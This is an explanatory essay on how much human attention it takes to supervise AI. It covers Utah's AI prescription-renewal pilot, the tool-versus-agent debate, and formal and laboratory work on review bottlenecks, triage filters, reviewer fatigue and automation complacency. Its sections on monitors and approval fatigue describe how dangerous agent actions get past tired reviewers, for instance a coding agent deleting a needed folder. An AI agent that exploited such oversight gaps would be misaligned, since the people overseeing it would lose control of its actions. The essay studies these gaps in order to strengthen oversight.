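# The human attention cost of supervising AI, and whether better design could cut it

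## Why supervision time counts in favour of autonomous AI

An *advisory tool* produces a warning, prediction, draft or plan and leaves the decision and the action to a person. An *autonomous agent* acts on its own conclusions without a person approving each action. Advice takes up human time because somebody has to notice it, understand it, check it and decide what to do. The *attention cost* of supervising an AI system is this time and mental effort, plus the disruption from interruptions. Autonomous agents avoid much of this cost, which is a leading reason to expect them to outcompete advisory tools. The strength of that reason depends on how large the attention cost is and how much of it better alerts, interfaces and checking aids can remove.

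### One prescription renewal, done three ways

A patient who has used the same blood pressure tablet for years is about to run out, and the clinic could use AI for the renewal in three ways. In the first, an advisory tool processes the patient's answers to a few questions and reports that a renewal looks appropriate. The physician then opens the record, works out why the patient takes this drug and at what dose, looks for a reason to refuse, and writes and sends the prescription. In the second, the system prepares the whole renewal and holds it until the physician approves it. The physician no longer has to write the prescription but still has to read the record and decide. In the third, the system sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy, and the physician hears of the case only if something in it triggers a rule.

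Utah is trying to let AI renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. Since January 2026 residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service that covers about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In the first phase of the state's pilots, a licensed physician reviews each refill before it reaches a pharmacist, and in the second the system may send it directly (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). Under the pilot's design, Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. For Legion Health, another company in the programme, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires a rate of agreement between physicians and the system above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. After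 that, physicians need to review only a monthly random sample.

Much of the point of autonomous AI is to save clinicians' time. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page lists a lighter workload first among the hoped-for benefits. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz foresees doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports. But about three months in, the state had no robust evidence of benefits. According to company data relayed by Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, or about one in four. The rest may have gone to a physician, failed a check or lapsed. A *triage filter*, an automatic step that decides which cases a person sees, saves attention only on the cases it lets through without review, and a cautious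 filter may let few through.

All three arrangements could run on the same software. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice developers make separately from its capability. They sort the levels by the user's role and illustrate them with one request, for help in understanding generative AI's economic impact in the United States. An *operator* plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page when she asks. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks and can take over the others. A *consultant* comments, requests changes and supplies what the agent lacks, such as a password. As the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises the scheme, an *approver* gives approval only in specified risky situations, and an *observer* can only monitor.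 Utah's first phase is stricter than the approver level because a physician must see every case, and approving all of fifty actions takes far more attention than approving one of them.

### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's reply

The best-known version of the argument over tools and agents is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), in which Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, and he offered Google Maps as a counterexample. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore. A tool like this calculates which action would maximise some measure, given the data, and then summarises the result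 for a person. An agent makes the same calculation but then executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, so they can nearly always build the tool. He expected the tool version of a very advanced AI to be extraordinarily useful and far safer, because it would have no goal of its own to advance by deceiving the user.

This safety argument leaves out the time a person spends reading the tool's output. With Google Maps, that time is negligible. A driver can take in a route at a glance, and a bad one wastes only a few minutes. A tool that proposes a cancer treatment or several thousand lines of code also ends by giving a person a summary to consider, but considering it may take longer than all the other steps combined.

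Karnofsky answered one competitive worry, that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be defying conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such launches. That reply addresses reckless builders, but not a clinic that drops its reviews because a year of them has turned up almost nothing. Karnofsky himself similarly allowed that a tool's operators could skip specific human reviews of its proposals for collecting data once experience had shown that those steps worked. Utah's taper follows the same logic, and enough tapering turns a tool into an agent without anyone being reckless. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction might explain why experts seemed unworried about AI, but that he no longer believed experts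 had such reasons. This change in his view of the experts leaves open whether tools are safer.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, makes an economic argument from competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program would make the whole process only twice as fast. (The general rule is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering.) As the program gets faster, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. Gwern argues that at some point it becomes worth replacing the person, even with an AI that is inferior in many other respects.

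Gwern also describes how the human contribution shrank in "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level won by leaving most of the play to the programs and choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects people to prefer them unless they are considerably worse.

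The trading example suits the argument unusually well because it concerns delay on a timescale too short for any person to contribute. By contrast, a patient who asks on Monday for tablets she needs on Friday loses nothing if a physician spends two minutes on the request on Tuesday. The clinic pays for two minutes of labour per request, and a second physician would shorten the queue without reducing the total labour. The trading example also treats the overseer's half of the time as fixed. If a better display cut that half to an eighth of its present length, the maximum speed-up would rise from twofold to sixteenfold. Whether anyone can achieve such a cut, in trading or elsewhere, is an empirical question.

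Gwern's second argument is that acting makes systems more intelligent, and it would hold even if reading a tool's output took no time. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to try will learn more than one given a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, the Go program, began by predicting the moves in recorded human games, and playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman strength. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except to communicate.

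No interface can answer this second argument, but it applies less widely than it seems to. Much of the acting on Gwern's list happens inside the computation or during training, and a system built that way can still give its conclusions to a person. For example, a program trained like AlphaGo could suggest moves to a human player. The argument is strongest for systems that must keep learning from the effects of their own actions in the world. The post *Tools want to become agents* raises another doubt about tools, also unrelated to attention, by suggesting that for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable tool could find might be to have its owner turn it into an agent.

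### Where the attention goes

"Attention" covers several kinds of work, and there is no reason to expect one remedy to suit them all. The prescription renewal involves at least five kinds of work.

The request interrupts whatever the physician was doing. She then has to work out who the patient is, why the patient takes the drug, and what else is going on. This can be slow if the system lacks the relevant records. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article cited by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues note that there is no public evidence that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, so a reviewer who wants them may have to look elsewhere. Finally, she has to check whether the output is correct, for instance whether the dose matches and whether a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, has had the necessary blood tests.

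A correct result may still be one that nobody wants. An old prescription may be genuine and the dose accurate, but the patient's life or health may have changed since it was written. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says he often finds such changes when he sees people after six months. Feng and colleagues give a milder example from research, in which the agent's plan to gather quantitative data contains no mistake for a checker to find, but the user would rather look at the research questions first.

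The last part is taking responsibility, which in Utah does not always require reading each refill. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, every refill is issued under a human physician's licence, including second-phase refills that the physician may never have looked at individually. This saves review time but leaves the physician with a risk she cannot inspect case by case. Jaiswal and colleagues doubt that anyone is clearly answerable in practice. They trace the responsibility through the developer, a contracted physician who reviewed an earlier batch, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who clicked through the terms of service.

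Better design can probably reduce some of these parts more easily than others. A clinic can save its routine requests and review them in one sitting, and software can show the blood test next to the proposed dose. It is harder to see how software could help when only the patient knows what they prefer, or when a rule requires a named professional to answer for the outcome.

Attention also declines with use. *Alert fatigue* is a declining response to warnings, including important ones, after exposure to many or irrelevant ones. A physician who has closed thirty pointless drug warnings in a morning might close the next one unread, even if it concerns a dangerous combination. *Approval fatigue* is the same decline in people who must repeatedly approve a system's actions. A programmer whose coding agent requests permission for every command might read the first ten requests carefully but approve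 the sixtieth by reflex, allowing the agent to delete a folder she needs.

*Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. If 10 of 100 alerts do, it is 10%. The *override rate* is the share of alerts that the recipient dismisses. If the physician dismisses 93 of those 100, it is 93%. Neither number means much without the other. Up to 90 of her dismissals could be correct, but at least three must be mistakes, since she followed only seven alerts and ten were real. A high override rate may therefore reflect a tired physician, a poor alert system or both.

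### A fixed price, or a neglected one

The amount of attention needed to supervise advisory AI may be fixed, because a person has to understand a decision in order to make it, understanding takes time, and a system that removes the need to understand is no longer advisory. Alternatively, supervision may take so much attention because little *design investment*, meaning money and effort spent on making output easier to supervise, has gone into reducing it. Path dependence could then keep the amount high, as developers and customers build on the arrangements they already have.

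Both accounts can be partly true, but they differ over the size of the *residual attention cost*, the attention still needed even with the best available design. If the attention needed is fixed, careful redesign should save little time, or save it only by letting more errors through. If neglected design is the main cause, redesign should cut the time sharply while people still catch as many errors. Measurements have to include errors as well as time, because a fall in reviewing time may mean only that people have stopped reviewing. As Gwern points out, people check a tool less the more they use and trust it.

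For people who want non-autonomous AI to remain competitive, the best use of their effort depends on whether better design can reduce supervision time. If it can't, they would need laws, liability rules or subsidies to hold back autonomous products that customers prefer. If supervision takes so long because its design has been neglected, they could also fund better design, which would ease some of the commercial pressure towards autonomy.

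Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a current proposal that depends on this. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that explains the world without acting in it. One component generates theories to explain the data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both attach explicit uncertainty to their results. Bengio and his colleagues want the system to speed up scientific research, help build more advanced AI safely, and serve as a guardrail on agents that other people build.

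The guardrail would need little human attention for each action. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action does harm and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit that people had set. The research assistant would need more attention, because scientists would have to read its explanations and decide what to do with them. To make checking easier, Bengio and colleagues propose presenting each explanation as a summary and letting a human or another AI ask for a deeper account of why each argument holds. If such aids can help experts judge the explanations quickly and soundly, a Scientist AI could compete with an autonomous research agent on more than safety. Otherwise, each improvement in the system would give people more to read.

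## What formal models say about the minimum cost of supervision

### How review limits speed

Amdahl's law, which Gwern applied to a trading program with a human overseer, shows how much review time matters. Suppose review takes a share r of the time a task took before AI, and AI then does the rest of the task s times faster. The whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

If human review takes a fraction r of the original task time, the total speed-up cannot exceed 1/r, however fast the AI becomes. When review takes 20% of the original time, the limit is a factor of 5. Better design that halves review to 10% would raise the limit to 10.

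Better review design saves a larger share of the total time when the AI is faster. Suppose a job takes 80 minutes of work and 20 minutes of review. If AI doubles the speed of the work, the job takes 60 minutes, and halving the review time saves a sixth of that. If AI does the work twenty times faster, the job takes 24 minutes, and halving the review time saves more than 40%. But an agent that skipped the review would finish in 4 minutes, six times as fast as with a 20-minute review and three and a half times as fast as with a 10-minute review. If AI did the work a hundred times faster, those multiples would grow to 26 and 13.5. Good design can roughly halve the speed advantage of skipping review, but as long as any review remains, that advantage grows as AI gets faster.

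The same law can also limit the gains from autonomous agents, because AI may speed up only a small part of a job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives the example of a process that spends 20% of its time generating a candidate design. Making that stage twenty times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and even an instant generator would raise that to just 1.25. The paper also notes that real work is not strictly sequential. A faster generator saves no time if its output was already waiting for a scheduled review, as when a clinic approves its prescription renewals in one sitting each afternoon.

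### What a check costs

Amdahl's law takes the review time as given. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models where the human effort comes from, counting the work of specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. Each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to task size. Liang admits that this result is little more than a restatement of the model's assumptions.

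For a customer choosing between products, the effort per decision matters more than the proportion. In Liang's simulations, it falls from 1.05 units when the agent can infer nothing about what the person wants, to 0.06 units when it can infer 99% of it. The agent's reliability also matters. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a person who wants at least an 80% chance that each stretch of work is sound has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9%, the interval is 223 steps. Liang stresses that each extra nine of reliability takes about as much engineering as the last, but by the same calculation each one also cuts the number of checks about tenfold.

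Some errors get past the reviewer and have to be repaired later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, therefore define the human time that an AI-assisted task takes as the review time plus the expected repair time. AI relieves an overloaded team only if this sum is smaller than the time needed to do the task by hand. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, review takes 15 minutes, and a bad draft that escapes review takes three hours to repair. If one draft in ten is bad and escapes review, the average is 33 minutes and the AI saves time. If three in ten do, the average is 69 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

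Repair time also weakens the case for dropping review. In this example, if skipping the 15-minute review raised the share of bad drafts from 10% to 20%, expected repair time would rise by 18 minutes. An autonomous system would then take up more human time than an advisory one, though people would spend that time later and perhaps in another department.

Average time per task can also hide delays. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one every two hours on average, and a person spends exactly an hour on each. The queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use gives an average wait of 30 minutes before the person starts a task. Now suppose AI reduces the usual task to a 15-minute review, but one task in ten also needs five hours of repair. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 45, but the average wait rises to about 68 minutes because tasks that arrive during a long repair must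 wait for it to finish.

### Rare harm and many alerts

When harmful actions are rare, reviewers spend most of their time approving harmless ones. Suppose a coding agent proposes 400 actions a day, 1% of them are harmful, and a person takes 30 seconds to check each. Full review takes 200 minutes. A triage filter that flags 90% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones would send the reviewer 3.6 harmful actions and 39.6 harmless ones on an average day. Checking these 43 or so actions takes about 22 minutes. The *escalation rate*, the share of actions the filter sends to a person, is about 11%. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is about 8%, or eleven false alarms for every harmful action.

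Even a good filter can produce this low figure. There are 99 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces most of the alerts. If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its actions are harmful, the filter still sends the reviewer about 40 alerts a day, almost as many as before, and fewer than 1% of them are real problems.

Making the filter more precise helps far more. If it flagged 2% of harmless actions instead of 10%, the reviewer of the original agent would see fewer than 12 actions a day, nearly a third of them harmful. The filter would miss no more harm than before. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the burden also grows with the number of actions. If the agent proposed 4,000 actions a day, the original filter would send the reviewer about 430, more than the original agent's entire daily output of 400.

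The filter lets through an average of 0.4 harmful actions a day that nobody sees. Whether this makes the system less safe depends on how well the reviewer would have done with all 400 actions. Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 95% of the harmful actions they see, while one who reviews 400 actions a day tires and catches 60% on average. Full review then misses 1.6 harmful actions a day. Partial review misses 0.58, made up of the 0.4 that the filter lets through and 0.18 that the fresh reviewer overlooks.

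Both catch rates are invented, and the result depends on them. If the reviewer stayed at 95% throughout, full review would miss only 0.2 actions a day and would be much safer than using the filter. The two arrangements miss equally many actions when the catch rate under full review is 85.5%, which is the filter's 90% multiplied by the fresh reviewer's 95%. This calculation treats the filter's mistakes and the reviewer's as unrelated. If both tend to overlook the same well-disguised actions, the filter adds fewer misses, because the reviewer would have missed many of those actions anyway.

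### Reviewers who tire

Emre Turan, an independent researcher, replaces the two fixed catch rates with a curve. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assumes that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, the capacity, and then gets steadily worse:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

The load is the number of reviews so far. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls to 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

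Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. He labelled the actions himself and scored their risk with a combination of fixed rules and a language model. A filter lets actions that score below a threshold go ahead and escalates the rest to the simulated reviewer, so moving the threshold changes the escalation rate. The filter lets dangerous actions through if it escalates too little, and the reviewer tires and misses them if it escalates too much.

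| Reviewer capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the simulated system lets through 42% of the dangerous actions at the best escalation rate and 57% when it escalates everything. Extra review makes the outcome worse at every capacity in the table.

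Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from real people, and he says the result follows from that assumption. Only data on people approving agents' actions could show how fast they tire. It is also unrealistic to assume that a reviewer starts out perfect. The percentages in the table are a poor guide to everyday use, because Turan chose difficult actions and about two-thirds of them count as dangerous, against 1% in the example above. The useful result is that if reviewers tire quickly enough, escalating more actions beyond a certain point lets more harm through.

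Under Turan's formula, fatigue depends on how many reviews one person has done, so five people with a capacity of 25 each could review all 125 actions and stay perfectly reliable. The total reviewing time would be the same. In practice, each person would also have to learn the context, and a small firm may not have five qualified people.

Other models leave out fatigue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes that human reviewers are always right and leaves tiredness to future work, so in that model the harm from escalating too much to them is delay. Bartolucci and Vivo show that careful review can decline even if nobody gets tired. When work is piling up, each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so a sensible reviewer lets more low-risk drafts pass unread and spends less time on the others. More staff or quicker checks would fix this, but rest would not.

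There must therefore be enough staff to handle the rate of escalation. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalated cases as a queue that grows without limit once they arrive faster than staff can handle them. Even a stable queue is useless if the average wait is longer than the time available to reverse the action. Neither problem arises in the 400-action example, because reviewing every action would take less than half of an eight-hour day. The main danger there is inattention, which hiring would fix only by giving each person fewer cases.

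### One person, several machines

Research on robots offers a formula that includes both autonomy and interface design. *Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise at once without their performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from the neglect time, for which a robot can work acceptably while its operator ignores it, and the interaction time, which the operator needs to get it going again:

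fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can run 10 of them. Making the robot autonomous enough to work alone for 18 minutes raises the number to 19, and so does keeping the original robot but improving the interface so that each interaction takes 30 seconds. In this formula, doubling the time a robot works alone has the same effect as halving the time it needs from the operator.

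They may not be equally easy to achieve. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had people race to find targets in a maze with three kinds of simulated robot, all with the same controls. An average of 1.46 robots were active at a time when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.11 when they could plan a path around nearby obstacles. Shrinking the display so that users had to scroll around the maze raised the computed effort per interaction by 25% to 46% and cut the average number of active planning robots to 3.97. Better robots made a much bigger difference than the display did, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers tested three kinds of robot against one deliberately worse display and did not try to build the best possible interface.

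The simple formula also leaves out any time a robot spends waiting for help because the operator is busy with another robot or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot in the example waits 2 minutes for help, fan-out drops from 10 to 4. Cutting the interaction to 30 seconds then raises fan-out only to 4.6, whereas cutting the wait to 30 seconds instead raises it to 7.

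In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of drone missions, accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The largest delays came from operators not realising that a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, this kind of delay reduced predicted capacity by 36%. An alert that tells the operator which drone needs help, and why, could therefore do more than an interface that only makes commands quicker to enter. Greater autonomy can also make operators lose track of the situation, because they get bored when they have little to do. Olsen and Goodrich add that a more independent robot may take longer to instruct, and could demand more attention overall if, for example, its orders had to be written in formal logic.

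### When an interruption is worth its cost

Alerts take up attention even when they are correct, so a good system has to decide when to send them. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and his colleagues worked out a rule for email. As Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) put it in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a system should alert the user when

value of telling the user now − expected cost of the interruption > 0

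The value of an alert is only what the user gains by hearing now rather than when they would next have checked. If a delayed approval costs a firm $1 a minute and the manager would check her messages in 20 minutes, telling her now is worth $20. Suppose an interruption costs $30 if she is concentrating and $5 if she is not. If there is a 50% chance that she is concentrating, the expected cost is $17.50, which is less than $20, so the system should alert her. If the chance is 80%, the expected cost is $25 and the message should wait.

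Bundling messages can justify an interruption that no single message would. Three messages worth $8 each would not justify separate interruptions at $17.50, but together they are worth $24, and one combined alert might cost only $20. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a working prototype that used calendars, microphones and a camera to estimate how busy the user was. It put a net dollar value on each incoming message and held back those whose disruption cost more than they were worth. The main difficulty is getting the inputs right, since the rule will suppress an important message if the system underestimates its urgency.

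A similar problem arises when several AI agents share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records for missing information, ask the person, or carry on with other parts of the task while they wait. The model assigns separate costs to notifying the person, the time the person spends answering, and delay. Sometimes an agent should ask early, because the person can answer while it works on something else. No rule based on each agent separately can always find the best order of questions, since answering one delays the others. The paper proposes a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations, this method reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. The total includes delay and computing as well as human attention, and the model assumes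 that every answer and every successful search is correct.

### Fewer checks or cheaper checks

A triage filter saves attention by deciding some cases itself. In the 400-action example, reviewing time falls from 200 minutes to 22 a day because about 357 actions take effect without anyone looking at them. For those actions, the system is an autonomous agent with limited authority granted by the people who set the filter. They may be right to grant it, but the time saved is not evidence that advice has become easier to supervise.

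By contrast, a better display that cut each check from 30 seconds to 10, without making the reviewer less accurate, would shorten full review from 200 minutes to 67. A person would still decide every case, so this is an improvement in advisory design. Combining it with autonomy would bring reviewing time down to about 7 minutes. Crediting that whole reduction to either design or autonomy would misjudge how well advisory tools can compete.

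What happens to the cases that nobody sees also matters. When a hospital system suppresses a drug warning, the physician still decides whether to prescribe, but when a filter on a coding agent raises no alert, the agent acts without a human decision. *SARC* requires that escalated actions be treated as denied if no one can review them in time. This saves attention without giving the system more power, but it blocks useful actions.

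Setting a filter's threshold also involves a value judgement about risk. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between such attitudes once, for all future cases. That can be an efficient use of human judgement, but the person is judging a policy before anyone has seen the particular cases.

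Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an email assistant that estimated the probability that a user wanted to schedule a meeting, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, whichever had the best expected result. For example, if failing to help a user who wants it loses 10 points, acting against the user's wishes loses 40, and asking always loses 2, the system should do nothing below a probability of 20%, ask between 20% and 95%, and act alone above 95%. If a better interface halves the loss from asking, the range for asking widens to between 10% and 97.5%. Making questions less burdensome therefore reduces the number of cases in which acting alone is the best choice, whereas a filter that only reduces the number of questions does the opposite.

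In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the probability that an error survives review falls exponentially with reviewing time, at a rate that depends on the reviewer's skill. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error, and reviewing for 23 minutes reduces the risk of missing one to 2%. A checking aid that doubled the rate would achieve the same result in about 12 minutes. The model also allows for errors that no amount of review would find, even with such an aid.

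The checks that need the least human attention are those a computer can do. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm every step, however long the proof is. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but that may mean reading a few lines instead of hundreds of pages. They don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Software tests can check code automatically in a similar way, though they cover only the cases that somebody thought to test.

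Liang points out that such checks do not reduce the effort of specifying a standard, because knowing whether an answer meets a standard does not tell anyone what the standard should be. An autonomous agent also needs to know what people want. If it guesses correctly from their records, an advisory tool could use the same guess. The agent therefore saves people more of this effort than the tool does only if it acts on its guess without asking.

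Many important tasks have no standard that a computer could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but paying experts to read every line is too expensive. They propose that one AI system set out its reasoning step by step while a competing system looks for a flaw, and that a person judge only a small part of the argument. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The systems must be able to write out reasoning that people could in principle check in full, and the honest one must be able to work out the right answer.

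A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. For a problem that a circuit of a million logic gates can solve, the judge has to inspect at most about 23 bits.

Even debate, which is meant to make each human check easier, can end up reducing the number of checks instead. In the 2023 proposal, people judge disputed steps while the systems are in training. Once the systems are in use, the debate continues without human feedback, and users trust an answer unless the rival system finds a flaw. A firm that wanted to keep a person in charge could have someone judge the disputed step each time. The theorems cover the number of such judgements, but not how long a person would take to make each one.

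## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

### Watching for rare signals

Turan had to assume how quickly a reviewer tires. Psychologists have measured a related decline since the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force asked for help with lapses among its radar operators. Norman Mackworth built a "clock test" to imitate a radar watch. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small regular steps and reported each time it took a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the *vigilance decrement*. Researchers have since found it in people who look for computer intrusions, supervise partly automated trains and control industrial plants.

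The performance of Mackworth's participants declined far more slowly than that of Turan's simulated reviewer, whose catch rate drops from 100% to 20% over the 40 reviews after the reviewer reaches capacity. At 30 seconds each, those 40 reviews would take 20 minutes. The comparison is loose, because a reviewer has to decide about every action while Mackworth's participants mostly had nothing to report. Still, it suggests that Turan's curve is steep.

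The timing of the decline is a reason to relieve people every half-hour or so. Two people who took turns would each watch only while they are most accurate, so together they would probably catch more signals than one person would. The total hours of watching would stay the same, as they do when several reviewers share Turan's actions.

### Complacency

Mackworth's participants had only one job, but people who supervise automation usually have others, since a major reason to automate is to free people for other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine's reliability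 stayed high, stayed low, or switched between the two every 10 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. This was evidence of *automation complacency*, reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. But when monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they could see the failures, but missed them when they had other tasks to do. This is a problem for saving attention, because the routine was useful only if participants could attend to something else.

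Complacency affects experts as well as novices, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring how prone people are to it. Complacency is more likely when a system is highly reliable, particularly if people get no explanation of what the system is doing.

Checking less can be reasonable, though. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled 22 studies in which people did one task by hand while an automated aid helped them with another. For each 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were correct, the share that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points, and the share they checked fell by about 5. When the aid stayed silent, checking fell by about 9 points for each 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct. The figures for checking are uncertain because only three of the articles reported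 checks on alarms and only two reported checks on silences. In Schuler's own experiments, participants gave up some accuracy on the aided task to spend more time on the manual one. That trade-off can be sensible when the aid is good, and calling it complacency assumes a standard for how much checking is enough.

### The ironies of automation

A decade before the complacency experiment, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that such trouble was likely in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both jobs are hard for someone who no longer runs the process. Manual skills fade without use, and an operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build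 that picture, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time. And if a firm installed the computer because it decides faster and better than people, an operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Mackworth's clock test does not support a claim that strong, because participants' accuracy declined gradually and did not collapse.

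The claim about taking over has more direct support. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and varied how much control participants kept. When the system failed, low *situation awareness* (a poor grasp of what was going on) went with slower decisions. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing of information. More automation did not significantly reduce the workload participants reported.

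Keeping people active can help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a computer found and identified targets while participants controlled the weapon's firing. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation. But the activity has to involve thinking about the process. Bainbridge notes that making operators keep a written log does not ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

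Computer advice can also create work instead of saving it. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's answers added to their workload.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also thought that if people had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. These remedies take up staff time or reduce the machine's efficiency. She rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The same objection applies to making a system alternate between high and low reliability, which kept Parasuraman's participants checking.

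The ironies of automation are worst for systems that run themselves in normal conditions but depend on a person in an emergency. An agent that never needed a person to step in would avoid them. An advisory tool would also avoid them if its user worked through each decision anyway, but that user would save little attention.

### False alarms and misses

An alarm can fail by sounding when there is no problem or by staying silent when there is one. Psychologists call acting on an alarm *compliance* and trusting its silence *reliance*. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond late or not at all. Misses reduce reliance, so people go back to watching the raw data, which takes up the attention the alarm was supposed to save.

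Designers of an alarm can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested this trade-off on student pilots. The students used a joystick to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on course to pass too close. In one experiment the alarm produced as many false alarms as misses, and in the other it produced four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alarm less readily but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that extra false alarms can be worth accepting to avoid misses.

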